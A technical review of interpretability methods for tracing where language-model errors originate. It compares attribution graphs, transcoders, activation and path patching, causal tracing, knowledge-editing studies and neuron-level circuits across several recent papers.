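A graph built at the last token of a step explains how the model predicts the next token. Any mistake in the step is already in the text by then, so the graph may show how the model responds to a wrong number instead of how it produced that number.

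The researchers also tested an earlier position, the last token before the step. The score fell from 92.5% to 86.0% on arithmetic and from 75.9% to 68.7% on true-or-false expressions, and barely changed on GSM8K. They suggest that the signs of a faulty computation are most complete once the step is finished. The drop could also occur if the model partly detects its mistake after writing it.

The 86.0% figure is more relevant to the origin of errors, because a mistake in the step can't have affected that graph. But if long or awkward expressions produce both unusual graphs and more mistakes, a classifier could predict errors from the expressions' difficulty without detecting anything that had gone wrong.

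The summary statistics limit what anyone can learn from a correct prediction. An unusually high average activity doesn't identify a faulty feature. Influence from error nodes is even harder to interpret, since it comes from what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. In a two-dimensional projection of the statistics, the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones. Some regions contained only correct steps, but every region with wrong steps also contained correct ones.

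*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traced the word "Wait", which a reasoning model wrote before reconsidering its answer. If models detect their own mistakes, one might expect to see it at this point. The tracing used features trained to capture what reasoning training had changed in the model. The features that contributed most promote words of hesitation, and the answer the model had just proposed, 70, made no meaningful contribution. This is some evidence that the model had not detected a wrong answer, but the graph treats the original model's computation as background, and the detection could have happened in that computation.

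### Two corrected calculations

The claim that changing a feature can repair an error rests on two cases. In the first, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. CRV flagged this step, and the researchers found a highly active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When they set the feature to zero, Llama added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147.

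In the second case, the expression was −(5 + (4 × 9)). Llama computed 41, then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. Amplifying a feature for multiplication made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gave −41.

Both changes worked, but Zhao and colleagues don't report a comparison with other features or how many attempts failed. The classifier only flagged the steps, so the researchers had to interpret the graphs to choose which features to change.

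The first case is weak evidence about origin for another reason. The wrong step began with the word "Multiply", and a last-layer feature for multiplication acts just before the model chooses that word. Suppressing this feature is similar to boosting "Oasis" just before the output in the Boardwalk example. The suppression corrects the answer, but explaining why the feature was so active at the wrong time would require tracing the graph further back.

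### Benchmark failures without transcoders

CRV's generated expressions are short, and its errors are of only a few kinds. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies more varied failures, using four public benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MATH for mathematics, EvalPlus for code, and GAIA2 for agent tasks that involve tools. The GAIA2 prompts average more than 12,000 tokens. The paper does not use transcoders, because they must be trained separately for each model and their graphs are usually limited to short prompts.

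In their graphs, each node is the model's whole internal state at one layer and token position. They start from $\Delta\ell$, the wrong token's logit minus that of a better token, and estimate how much each state $h$ contributed to it as

$$R \approx h \odot \frac{\partial \Delta\ell}{\partial h},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The gradient comes from a backward pass with modified rules for the nonlinear parts of the network, a method called AttnLRP. A positive total means that the state favoured the wrong token.

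The researchers chose the two tokens by finding the first token at which the response went wrong, then an alternative that would lead the model to continue correctly. Only 17% of the GAIA2 failures passed this and the other filters, compared with 20% for EvalPlus, 21% for IFEval and 41% for MATH. The researchers excluded about four fifths of the 926 initial failures, most often because they found no suitable alternative. The results therefore apply to failures that depend on a single token, which are presumably the easiest to trace.

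Even among these, many remained unexplained. In the first round of labelling, the annotators assigned no cause to 3 of 21 IFEval cases, 7 of 19 EvalPlus cases and 11 of 16 MATH cases. These counts are rough because the two annotators agreed on only 47–71% of labels. After they discussed the categories, their agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%, but 10 of the 34 cases in that round still had no explanation.

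The most common cause identified was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt. For example, one user asked for an itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction did little to make that comma less likely, whereas it had a clear effect in the larger Qwen3-4B.

A heatmap of the input tokens is enough to explain cases like this, without a graph. Heatmaps were enough for 34 of the 57 cases in a supplementary analysis of IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH. In the first round of labelling, heatmaps and graphs together explained 35 of 56 cases. The two counts may come from different stages of labelling, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the graphs explained few failures that the heatmaps didn't.

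In one case where the graph did help, the model had finished repeating a request and should have started its answer with an opening double bracket, but it wrote "First", a word from the user's instructions. The graph shows that support for the bracket exceeded support for "First" at layer 16, but contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 put "First" ahead again. It shows where the wrong token moved ahead but not what those layers computed, because a whole internal state has no single readable meaning.

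The same limitation may account for many of the unexplained MATH failures. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175²⁰, which starts 1.41, but after "1.4" it ranked 0 above the correct digit, 1. The addition circuit in Haiku had separate features for the last digit and the approximate size at a single token position, and a graph with one node for each layer and position would merge them. Tan and colleagues also suspect that numerical errors need a finer analysis. But with only 0.6 billion parameters, Qwen3-0.6B may lack a reliable way to calculate such a power, in which case a finer graph might not reveal a clear fault either.

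Larger models corrected most of the IFEval failures, and in the corrected cases the instructions counted more strongly against the wrong token. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. But part of this shift follows from the method, because relevance divides up the logit difference. When that difference turns against the wrong token, the relevance of the prompt tends to do so too. How relevance is distributed over the prompt is more informative than the overall shift.

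A separate test supports using the heatmaps to find what drives an error. In 60 failures, masking the input tokens that the heatmaps ranked highest always changed the model's top choice from the wrong token to a different one, after an average of 1.7 masked tokens. Masking by ordinary gradient rankings took an average of 3.7 tokens and failed in a few cases. With either method, the new top choice isn't necessarily correct.

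Tan and colleagues also looked for distinct types of failure in the 23 graphs of cases that the heatmaps had not explained, but found none that held up. Grouping the graphs by how relevance built up across the layers gave different groups from grouping them by where the relevance came from. The largest changes usually came in the last third of the 28 layers, and the researchers recommend concentrating repairs there. Such repairs may be a good way to change an answer, but the error may have begun in different layers from those that determine the choice of token.

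### Finding the failed step in an agent's memory

Some errors begin in an earlier call to the model. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied agents that store facts about a user between conversations. One call extracts facts from a conversation (Write), another decides whether to add, update or delete a stored fact (Manage), and a third answers a question from the stored facts (Read). In one example, Qwen3-0.6B overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. The error would become visible only when the user later asked about the car.

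The researchers used per-layer transcoders to trace Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each operation in each model, they built 200 graphs from cases the model had handled correctly and collected the features that recurred. On held-out cases, they switched off the ten most important features and compared the effect with that of switching off random features from the same layers.

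In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the Manage features changed the probability of the output by 26 percentage points more than random ones did. The Write and Read features first had a detectable effect in the 4-billion-parameter model. The same order appeared in two Gemma 3 models. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can route memories before they can reliably extract or use them.

The type of graph might explain part of this. The smallest Qwen model still answered 34% of the questions correctly, so something in it was extracting and using facts. Attention heads are well suited to copying a fact from the prompt, but these graphs hold attention fixed and trace only the MLP path. The effect might also have been spread across too many features for a test of ten to detect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, switching off 100 Write features instead of 10 increased the effect from 22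 to 36 points.

To diagnose failures, they took questions that the full system answered wrongly and reran only the Read call. They switched off 30 features associated with each operation in turn, and blamed the operation whose features most supported the model's answer. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this method matched the labelled cause in 76.2% of 193 failures. Always blaming Read would have been right in 79 of them, or 41%, although the paper lists 51% for this baseline. A language model that read the full record of the agent's calls scored 73.1%, only about six fewer correct diagnoses.

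The method failed to identify the labelled cause in 43% of failures at 4 billion parameters, 24% at 8 billion and 30% at 14 billion. Some of these misses may be due to errors in the labels, which came partly from a language model that agreed with people 79–84% of the time. Mao and colleagues attribute the drop in success from 8 to 14 billion to computation that is spread over more features. The transcoders may also have contributed, because those for the smallest and largest models were sparser than those for the two in between. All four replacement models predicted the same next token as the underlying model at least 97% of the time on these prompts, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

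The method diagnoses an error by associating the features active in the Read call with the operation that failed. It takes those features from graphs of successful cases, and doesn't follow a graph back to the error. If the model failed to extract a fact, the fault lies in an earlier call, which the method never traces. A developer can therefore use the diagnosis to decide which operation to inspect, but not to learn what went wrong inside it.

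The researchers were less successful at correcting errors than at diagnosing them. When they amplified the Write and Read features throughout each model, only the 8-billion-parameter model improved consistently at recalling facts, from 90.0% to between 91.8% and 93.2%. Its accuracy on questions rose by at most 2.4 percentage points and fell slightly at the highest setting. In the 4-billion-parameter model, multiplying the features by five cut recall from 83.8% to 21.8%, but multiplying them by ten raised it to 86.6%. In the largest model, switching the features off improved recall, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they extract facts.

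### Which models had been traced by late 2026

The error studies above use fairly small open models. Hanna and Ameisen had traced Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters in their work on planning, and released the transcoders that Mao and colleagues used. *circuit-tracer* also supports larger open models, so the limit isn't technical. Anthropic has gone further with its own models, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to the graphs in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, but it doesn't publish their sizes.

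Other papers extended the method to different kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies it to the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which takes images as well as text. The final circuits still have to be derived by human experts. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces the image generators FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. To correct the colour that a model gives an object by default, it used graphs to choose which features to change. This worked better than choosing features that were active together, but in Stable Diffusion the changes still destroyed about a third of the objects.

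## Locating errors by patching the model itself

An attribution graph depends on an imperfect learned copy of the model's MLPs. A researcher can avoid relying on this copy by changing a state inside the model itself, letting the model finish its computation, and observing what happens to the answer.

Patching the model itself needs no transcoder, so no error nodes hide part of the computation. Later attention heads can respond to the change instead of keeping their original patterns. If restoring one internal state corrects a wrong answer, the result applies directly to the underlying model, without having to show that a replacement model works the same way.

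### Swapping one state and rerunning the model

The basic technique is activation patching, which compares two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and notes the output. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one state, such as an MLP's output at one token, with its saved clean value. If the model now answers "Paris", that state carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

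The recovery score expresses the result as a fraction:

$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model favours the clean answer, for example by its probability. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example in which a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle, but only 0.001 after they scramble the landmark's name. Suppose that restoring one MLP output raises this to 0.40 (an invented figure). The score is then 0.399/0.922, or about 0.43. The researcher repeats this for every layer and position. In GPT-J, the 28-layer model they mainly studied, a ten-token prompt would need 280 patched runs for the MLPs alone.

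A high score doesn't by itself show where an error originated. Restoring the whole residual stream at the last token after the final layer always gives a score of 1, because the model computes the logits from that state alone. A state from the middle of the model also carries everything earlier layers computed. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes activation patching as finding where a signal becomes effective, which includes places that merely route or combine it.

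*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the procedure above denoising. It tests whether a clean state is enough to restore the answer. The reverse, noising, copies a corrupted state into the clean run to test whether the clean state was necessary. The two tests can disagree. Haiku's lookup feature for 6 + 9 needs both digits, so if the corrupted prompt changed both, restoring only one would have no effect, but corrupting either one in the clean run would break the step. If two components can each supply the answer alone, restoring either is enough, but corrupting only one has no effect.

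### Causal tracing

The best-known early use of patching on facts is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied it to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, instead of writing a second prompt, and then restored clean states one at a time. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings.

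The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. States near the output also had strong effects, as expected.

Meng and colleagues also tested how the early states had their effect. They restored a state but held the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which did not happen when the researchers held attention at its corrupted values instead. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

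Later work suggests the location is less sharply defined. When Zhang and Nanda swapped in another subject instead of adding noise, the peak around layer 16 was no longer prominent. Across the settings they tried, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping did. Part of the peak also came from restoring several neighbouring MLPs together, which had 1.4 to 1.75 times the summed effect of restoring each one separately.

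Noise may disrupt the model's normal mechanisms as well as remove information. One experiment tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Restoring one group of attention heads recovered the model's full preference for "Mary" after a name was swapped, but only about half of it after noise was added. Noise doesn't always produce sharper peaks in the patching results, though, and on some arithmetic problems swapping tokens did.

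### Paths between components

An ordinary patch affects everything later in the model. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen component, so it can show how two components are connected. Suppose an MLP at "Boardwalk" influences the answer, and a later attention head reads from that MLP. The MLP may act only through the head, or it may write to the output directly while the head strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching can distinguish them because the direct path has an effect only in the second case.

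This matters for tracing an error because a faulty head could corrupt a correct signal in either arrangement, but each would need a different repair. But the number of paths grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with whole residual-stream states, moving to smaller components, and testing paths last.

### Estimating patches from a gradient

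Attribution patching reduces the cost by estimating what each patch would do. If $M(a)$ is the measured output when a component has activation $a$, and the patch would change that activation by $\delta$, then

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\approx \nabla_a M\cdot\delta.$$

The gradient on the right measures how the output responds to a tiny change, and the method assumes that this rate stays constant for larger changes. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects across all layers and heads.

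The assumption fails badly when attention is saturated. Suppose a head chooses between two words, and a difference of 5 in their raw scores gives the first word a weight of 0.993. Near that point, the weight changes by only 0.0066 per unit. If a patch reverses the difference to −5, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.07, but the weight falls by 0.99. Attention to the wrong word could therefore cause an error and still look unimportant. *AtP* (2024) addresses this case by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only after that.

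In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), attribution patching's estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects of patching connections. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated and exact effects in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error on factual prompts was 42–69% of the range of true effects.

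They trace most of the error to nonlinear responses in later layers and correct for it with a second-derivative term, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. On the task of choosing the right name, applying the correction in five small steps cut the error in Llama 3.1 8B from 19.8% to 3.5%. On factual prompts, the same correction lowered it only from 53.2% to 48.7%. Those prompts were corrupted by inserting a random token, which may cause larger disturbances than a natural replacement. Even so, the result suggests that researchers should check important factual estimates with exact patches.

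Such checks can be limited to part of the model. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, so it uses a few exact patches to correct the other estimates. The reliability of the estimates also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which studies models that control robots, reports a correlation of 0.946 between estimated and exact effects in one model. In another, the type of change with the largest estimated positive effect actually had a negative effect.

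### How the contrast shapes the result

Even exact patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a sentence about the Louvre finds where the model handles the landmark, and patching from an Italian version finds where it represents the language. In Haiku, patching between the questions about Karpathy and Batson would reveal the effect of recognising a name, but would miss the general conversation features that push towards refusal in both.

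Patching has an advantage here over a default attribution graph, which leaves out inactive features. Copying a state from the Batson run into the Karpathy run could restore the missing "can't answer" signal even if no one knew which feature had failed to activate.

The choice of metric can also hide a cause. In the Space Needle example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.001 in the corrupted run, so a component that works against the right answer can lower it by at most 0.001. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend the difference between the two answers' logits, which has no such floor. In GPT-2 small, this metric detected both of the known attention heads that work against the correct name, whereas probability missed one when Zhang and Nanda used swapped names. Such components are obvious places to look when a model gives a wrong answer.

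Rephrasing a prompt may also change the apparent location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 after "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 when the prompt asked for the city, and to layer 20 when it described the tower as an iconic structure. The model may recall the fact differently depending on the wording, or the method may be unstable, and we can't determine which from the three layer numbers.

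Backup components cause a different problem. When researchers disable certain attention heads, previously idle heads partly replace them. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the replacements compensate for about 70% of the loss. If a head adds 10 to the wrong answer's logit, removing it might then lower the logit by only 3. They argue that the effect is usually still visible, but the wrong answer could still have the highest logit, and a researcher might conclude that the head wasn't responsible.

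Weak results at every layer are similarly ambiguous. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) notes that they could mean that the computation is spread across many layers or that the test missed a localized cause. Testing groups of layers can help, but Zhang and Nanda's results show that a group's effect should not be attributed to its middle layer.

A connection found by patching may be just one of several that would have worked. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used patching to extract 75 circuits, or sets of connections, for copying a sequence in five small Pythia models. The circuits differed with word frequency and even between repeated extractions, but were largely interchangeable in what they computed. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

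### Finding a correct run to compare with an error

Causal tracing starts from a clean run in which the model gives the right answer. Hase and colleagues kept 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. *PRISM Edit* (2026) kept 533 that its model answered correctly, explaining that the effect of restoring a state is meaningful only if the clean answer is correct. Because this filter removes the cases where the model fails, the results describe successful recall and can only suggest where to look for an error.

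To investigate the Boardwalk answer, a researcher could look for a rephrased question that the model gets right. Patching would then show which states account for the difference. But rephrasing often changes the number of tokens, and *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excluded such cases because the token positions no longer matched one to one.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) avoids this by comparing a correct and a hallucinated response to the same prompt. But the model's internal states are identical in both runs until random sampling selects different tokens. Patching can therefore show how the response develops after that point, but not why the model gave the first wrong token a substantial probability.

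Another method compares two versions of a model. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) studies models that make mistakes about other subjects after an edit to one fact. It copies states from the edited model into the original and checks which ones make the right answer less likely. The prompt stays the same, but the method needs a similar model that gets the answer right, and few errors have one.

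Researchers can do without a contrasting prompt by setting a component's output to zero or to its average. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to use one, because these cruder changes affect every kind of information the component carries and tend to push the model further from its normal states.

### Where a fact appears and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used their causal traces to decide where to edit a model. Their method, ROME, makes a small change to the weights of one MLP so that the model associates a subject with a new fact. The edits worked well, which seemed to support the claim that the original fact had been stored in that MLP.

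Hase and colleagues tested this claim fact by fact. If it were right, an edit should work best at the layer where tracing finds the strongest effect for that fact. They found almost no relationship between the tracing results and editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

One reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this isn't the whole explanation. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

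*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the link between tracing and editing success varied among models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the tracing effect and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked in many layers where the tracing effect was small. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit for an individual fact.

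Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows which states carry information about a fact, while an edit can override that information from an earlier or later layer. A successful edit at layer 6 therefore doesn't show that an error arose there.

### One planted error, seen three ways

A planted error allows a more direct comparison because its source is known. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited Gemma 2 2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They used MEMIT, a relative of ROME that spreads the edit over several MLPs, here in layers 3 to 10. The edit targets the output of those MLPs at the last token of the landmark's name.

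Activation patching would treat the original model as the clean run and the edited model as the corrupted run. Restoring the residual stream at that token before layer 3 should have no effect, because the two models are still identical at that point. Restoring it after layer 10 should bring back much of the preference for "Paris". This would locate the error to a token position and a range of layers, which is close to its true origin.

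Path patching could then test which later heads carry the false information to the end of the prompt. It might find a path from an MLP in layer 8, through one of these heads, to the logit for "Rome", but it would not show what information travels along that path.

The attribution graphs supply some of those names. Friedman and Song used the same cross-layer transcoder to build one graph for each version of the model, then looked for features that appeared or disappeared between versions. At the end of the prompt, a feature for French words disappeared, and a layer-20 feature that responds to phrases such as "in Rome, Italy" appeared. At the landmark's last token, a layer-17 feature that promotes "Italy" appeared. Others represented Roman antiquity and the papacy.

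The graph is hardest to read where the error began. Two of the new features in the edited layers, in layers 5 and 7, had no clear meaning. They also appeared in several unrelated edits, so Friedman and Song suspect that they reflect the editing procedure rather than the fact. The edit also damaged the graph, leaving only 49% of the influence on "Rome" traceable to the prompt rather than to error nodes. In their wider tests, this share typically fell by about 30 percentage points on edited facts and hardly changed on unrelated ones. A natural error might disrupt the graph less, or it might have no single source.

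| | Activation patching | Path patching | Attribution patching | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely result for "Rome" | Layers 3–10 at the landmark's last token | A route from those MLPs through a head to the output | An estimate of the activation-patching result | Features for Italy and Rome leading to the output |
| Needs a contrast | Usually | Usually | Usually | No, but one helps |
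| Cost | One run per state | At least one run per path | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all states | Transcoder training, then one backward pass per target node |
| Attention | Later heads respond | Heads respond along the chosen path | Gradient estimates the response | Patterns stay frozen |
| Readability | A location | A connection between locations | A location | Often a chain of labelled concepts |
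| Evidence of cause | Direct, for the chosen contrast | Direct, for the chosen contrast and path | An estimate to check | A hypothesis to test |

Patching gives more direct evidence than an attribution graph, but it supports a less specific claim. A patch can show that an MLP's output at one token determines whether the model answers "Paris" or "Rome". That output contains many kinds of information, and the patch replaces all of them, whereas a graph can identify a specific feature, such as one for Italy.

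### Using patching and graphs together

Friedman and Song combined the two approaches by using the graphs to select features, then changing those features in the original Gemma model. They did this by constrained patching, which controls a feature's effect over a fixed range of layers. Changing a single feature rarely changed the answer much, so they tested groups of features on 24 edited facts. Activating the top 5% of newly appeared features raised the false answer's logit, relative to the average logit, by 9.98. Activating the same number of features chosen for their influence alone raised it by 5.90. The two selections were about equally effective at suppressing the original answer.

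The comparison between models therefore helped find features that promote the new answer, but a single ordinary graph was nearly as useful for finding features that support the old one. The researchers also chose the best strength for each group from a range that went up to eight times normal activity, so the changes could be far from normal, as with the Texas features.

For a natural error, a researcher could start with attribution patching across the whole model and check the largest or least reliable estimates with exact patches. This would narrow the search to a few layers and tokens, where an attribution graph could suggest which features the model was representing. The researcher could then test this by changing those features in the underlying model and letting attention change in response.

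Disagreements between the methods would also be useful. If patching has a strong effect where the graph contains only error nodes, the transcoder has probably missed the relevant computation. If the effect works by changing where a later head attends, frozen attention patterns could explain why the graph doesn't show it. If a feature has a large influence in the graph but patching there has no effect, a backup component may have compensated, the two runs may share that step, or the feature may belong to a route that only the transcoder uses.

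## Neurons and per-layer transcoders as alternatives

When patching and an attribution graph disagree, the problem may be the transcoder rather than the graph itself. One response is to build the graph from units closer to the underlying model, either the model's own neurons or the features of per-layer transcoders. People who favour this approach accept that attribution graphs are useful, but doubt that a cross-layer transcoder justifies the resources needed to train it or the extra distance it puts between the graph and the model.

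### Shorter paths and better scores

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with both alternatives and reported shorter paths as one advantage. A path's length is the number of edges between a prompt token and the output, and the average weights each path by its influence. In the small graph worked through earlier, two paths of two edges each contribute a total of 1.15 to the logit, and the three-edge path through both A and B contributes 1.44, so the average length is about 2.6.

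In one example prompt, the average path length in the attribution graph was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The shorter paths make the cross-layer graph much easier to follow, though one example can't show how large the difference usually is. The cross-layer graph may also skip steps that the underlying model takes.

The comparison of graph scores is broader because it uses an evaluation set of prompts. Cross-layer transcoders had better replacement and completeness scores than per-layer ones, so error nodes accounted for less of the computation. Both scored far better than neurons. But Ameisen and colleagues chose which neurons to keep by how active they were, and the result depends heavily on this choice.

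### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier work underrated neurons, partly because some comparisons used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of its neurons. The nonlinear function gives each neuron a distinct role, but each output entry mixes many neurons. Circuits of neurons needed about one-hundredth as many units as circuits of output entries.

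The second reason is the attribution rule, the formula that estimates how much each unit matters. A common choice, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. Arora and colleagues used a rule called RelP, which needs only one backward pass. It gives neuron $v$ the score

$$\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $x'$ is a contrasting prompt, and $m$ measures the model's preference for one answer over another.

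RelP computes this gradient with attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen, as in an attribution graph. It also has to deal with the gated MLPs of current models, in which a neuron's activity is a product,

$$a = s(g)\,g\,u.$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are two different readings of the residual stream, and $s(g)$ is a number between 0 and 1. RelP holds $s(g)$ fixed and halves the gradient that passes through the product. Suppose $s(g)=1$, $g=3$ and $u=2$, so the neuron's activity is $a=6$. Without the halving, multiplying each reading by its gradient would give 6 for $g$ and 6 for $u$, which counts the activity twice. With the halving, each reading gets a score of 3, and the two scores add up to 6.

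Arora and colleagues tested this rule on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. On 40 other pairs, they kept the highest-scoring neurons (the circuit), set the rest to their average activity, and measured the fraction of the preference that remained, which is similar to the recovery score in activation patching. In a reverse test, they set only the circuit's neurons to their average activity, which should remove the preference.

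Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, although Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at each token position. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features needed about as many units. The result held up reasonably well in two Gemma 2 models and when the researchers scored the neurons without a contrasting prompt.

The edges were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the preference. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. They compared neurons only with autoencoders, so the agreement results are not direct evidence about transcoders.

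### Texas and addition again

Arora and colleagues then looked for two of the mechanisms that Anthropic had found in Haiku. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a circuit of 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Suppressing any group except the one for "state" changed the top answer.

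Changing the activity of a single neuron that promotes capitals was also enough to make the model answer with the name of the state on most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that the model represents the step from state to capital internally, and obtaining it required no transcoder.

The groups don't fit their names exactly. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "Austin" neuron is "words ending in 'un'". The supernodes in Anthropic's graphs have similar mismatches, such as the Michael Jordan feature that responds more strongly to "synergy". But in the neuron graph, the researchers also set aside the other 234 neurons, whose role in the answer remains unexplained.

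The researchers gave the model all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. They found neurons for each possible last digit of the sum, and plots of their effects showed the same diagonal stripes as in Haiku. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may represent the approximate size of the sum. As a check, the researchers also looked for neurons tied to the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, 7 or 9. They found none, as expected of a model that adds in base 10.

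This confirms that neurons can carry the pattern, but the researchers already knew which pattern to search for. They would have been unlikely to find it from the neurons' automatic descriptions. For example, one neuron marks sums ending in 7, but its description is about years, such as 2017, in texts on US presidents. Someone tracing an unfamiliar error would have to rely on such descriptions.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

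If neurons can reproduce these findings, transcoder features may partly duplicate neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this on 13 public sets of transcoders, 11 of them per-layer.

A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the neuron responds to a different direction in the residual stream in each case. To compare neurons with transcoder features, Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two units, each with its own encoder and decoder vector. They compared these vectors with those of the features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They called a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both had a similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 to those of the same neuron.

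This test is demanding because the vectors in Gemma 3 4B have 2,560 entries, and two random vectors of that length typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, only 8.9% of the features in one transcoder passed, but they accounted for 63.8% of all feature activations. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. In attribution graphs, neuron features also made up at least 40% of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested except one, where they made up about 38%. They were much rarer in early layers.

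However, a neuron feature isn't an exact copy of its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, these features were typically active only about a third as often as the neurons they matched. The transcoder may keep only the clearest part of what a neuron represents.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether the remaining features correspond to anything in the MLP. In one test, they compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to tiny changes in their input. In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. It stayed the same when they used only the neuron features, but fell to about 0.05 when they used only the other features. This is good evidence that the neuron features account for most of the transcoder's match to the MLP's local behaviour, although even the full transcoder matched it poorly.

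Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, and looked for features that appeared in both. In TopK transcoders with about 128,000 features, roughly 16,500 features recurred, and 11,100 of those were neuron features. They conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's own results for JumpReLU, the activation function in Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, make this conclusion look too strong. In JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features, about 67,000 features recurred, but there were only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 80% of the recurring features were something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they haven't explained what these features represent.

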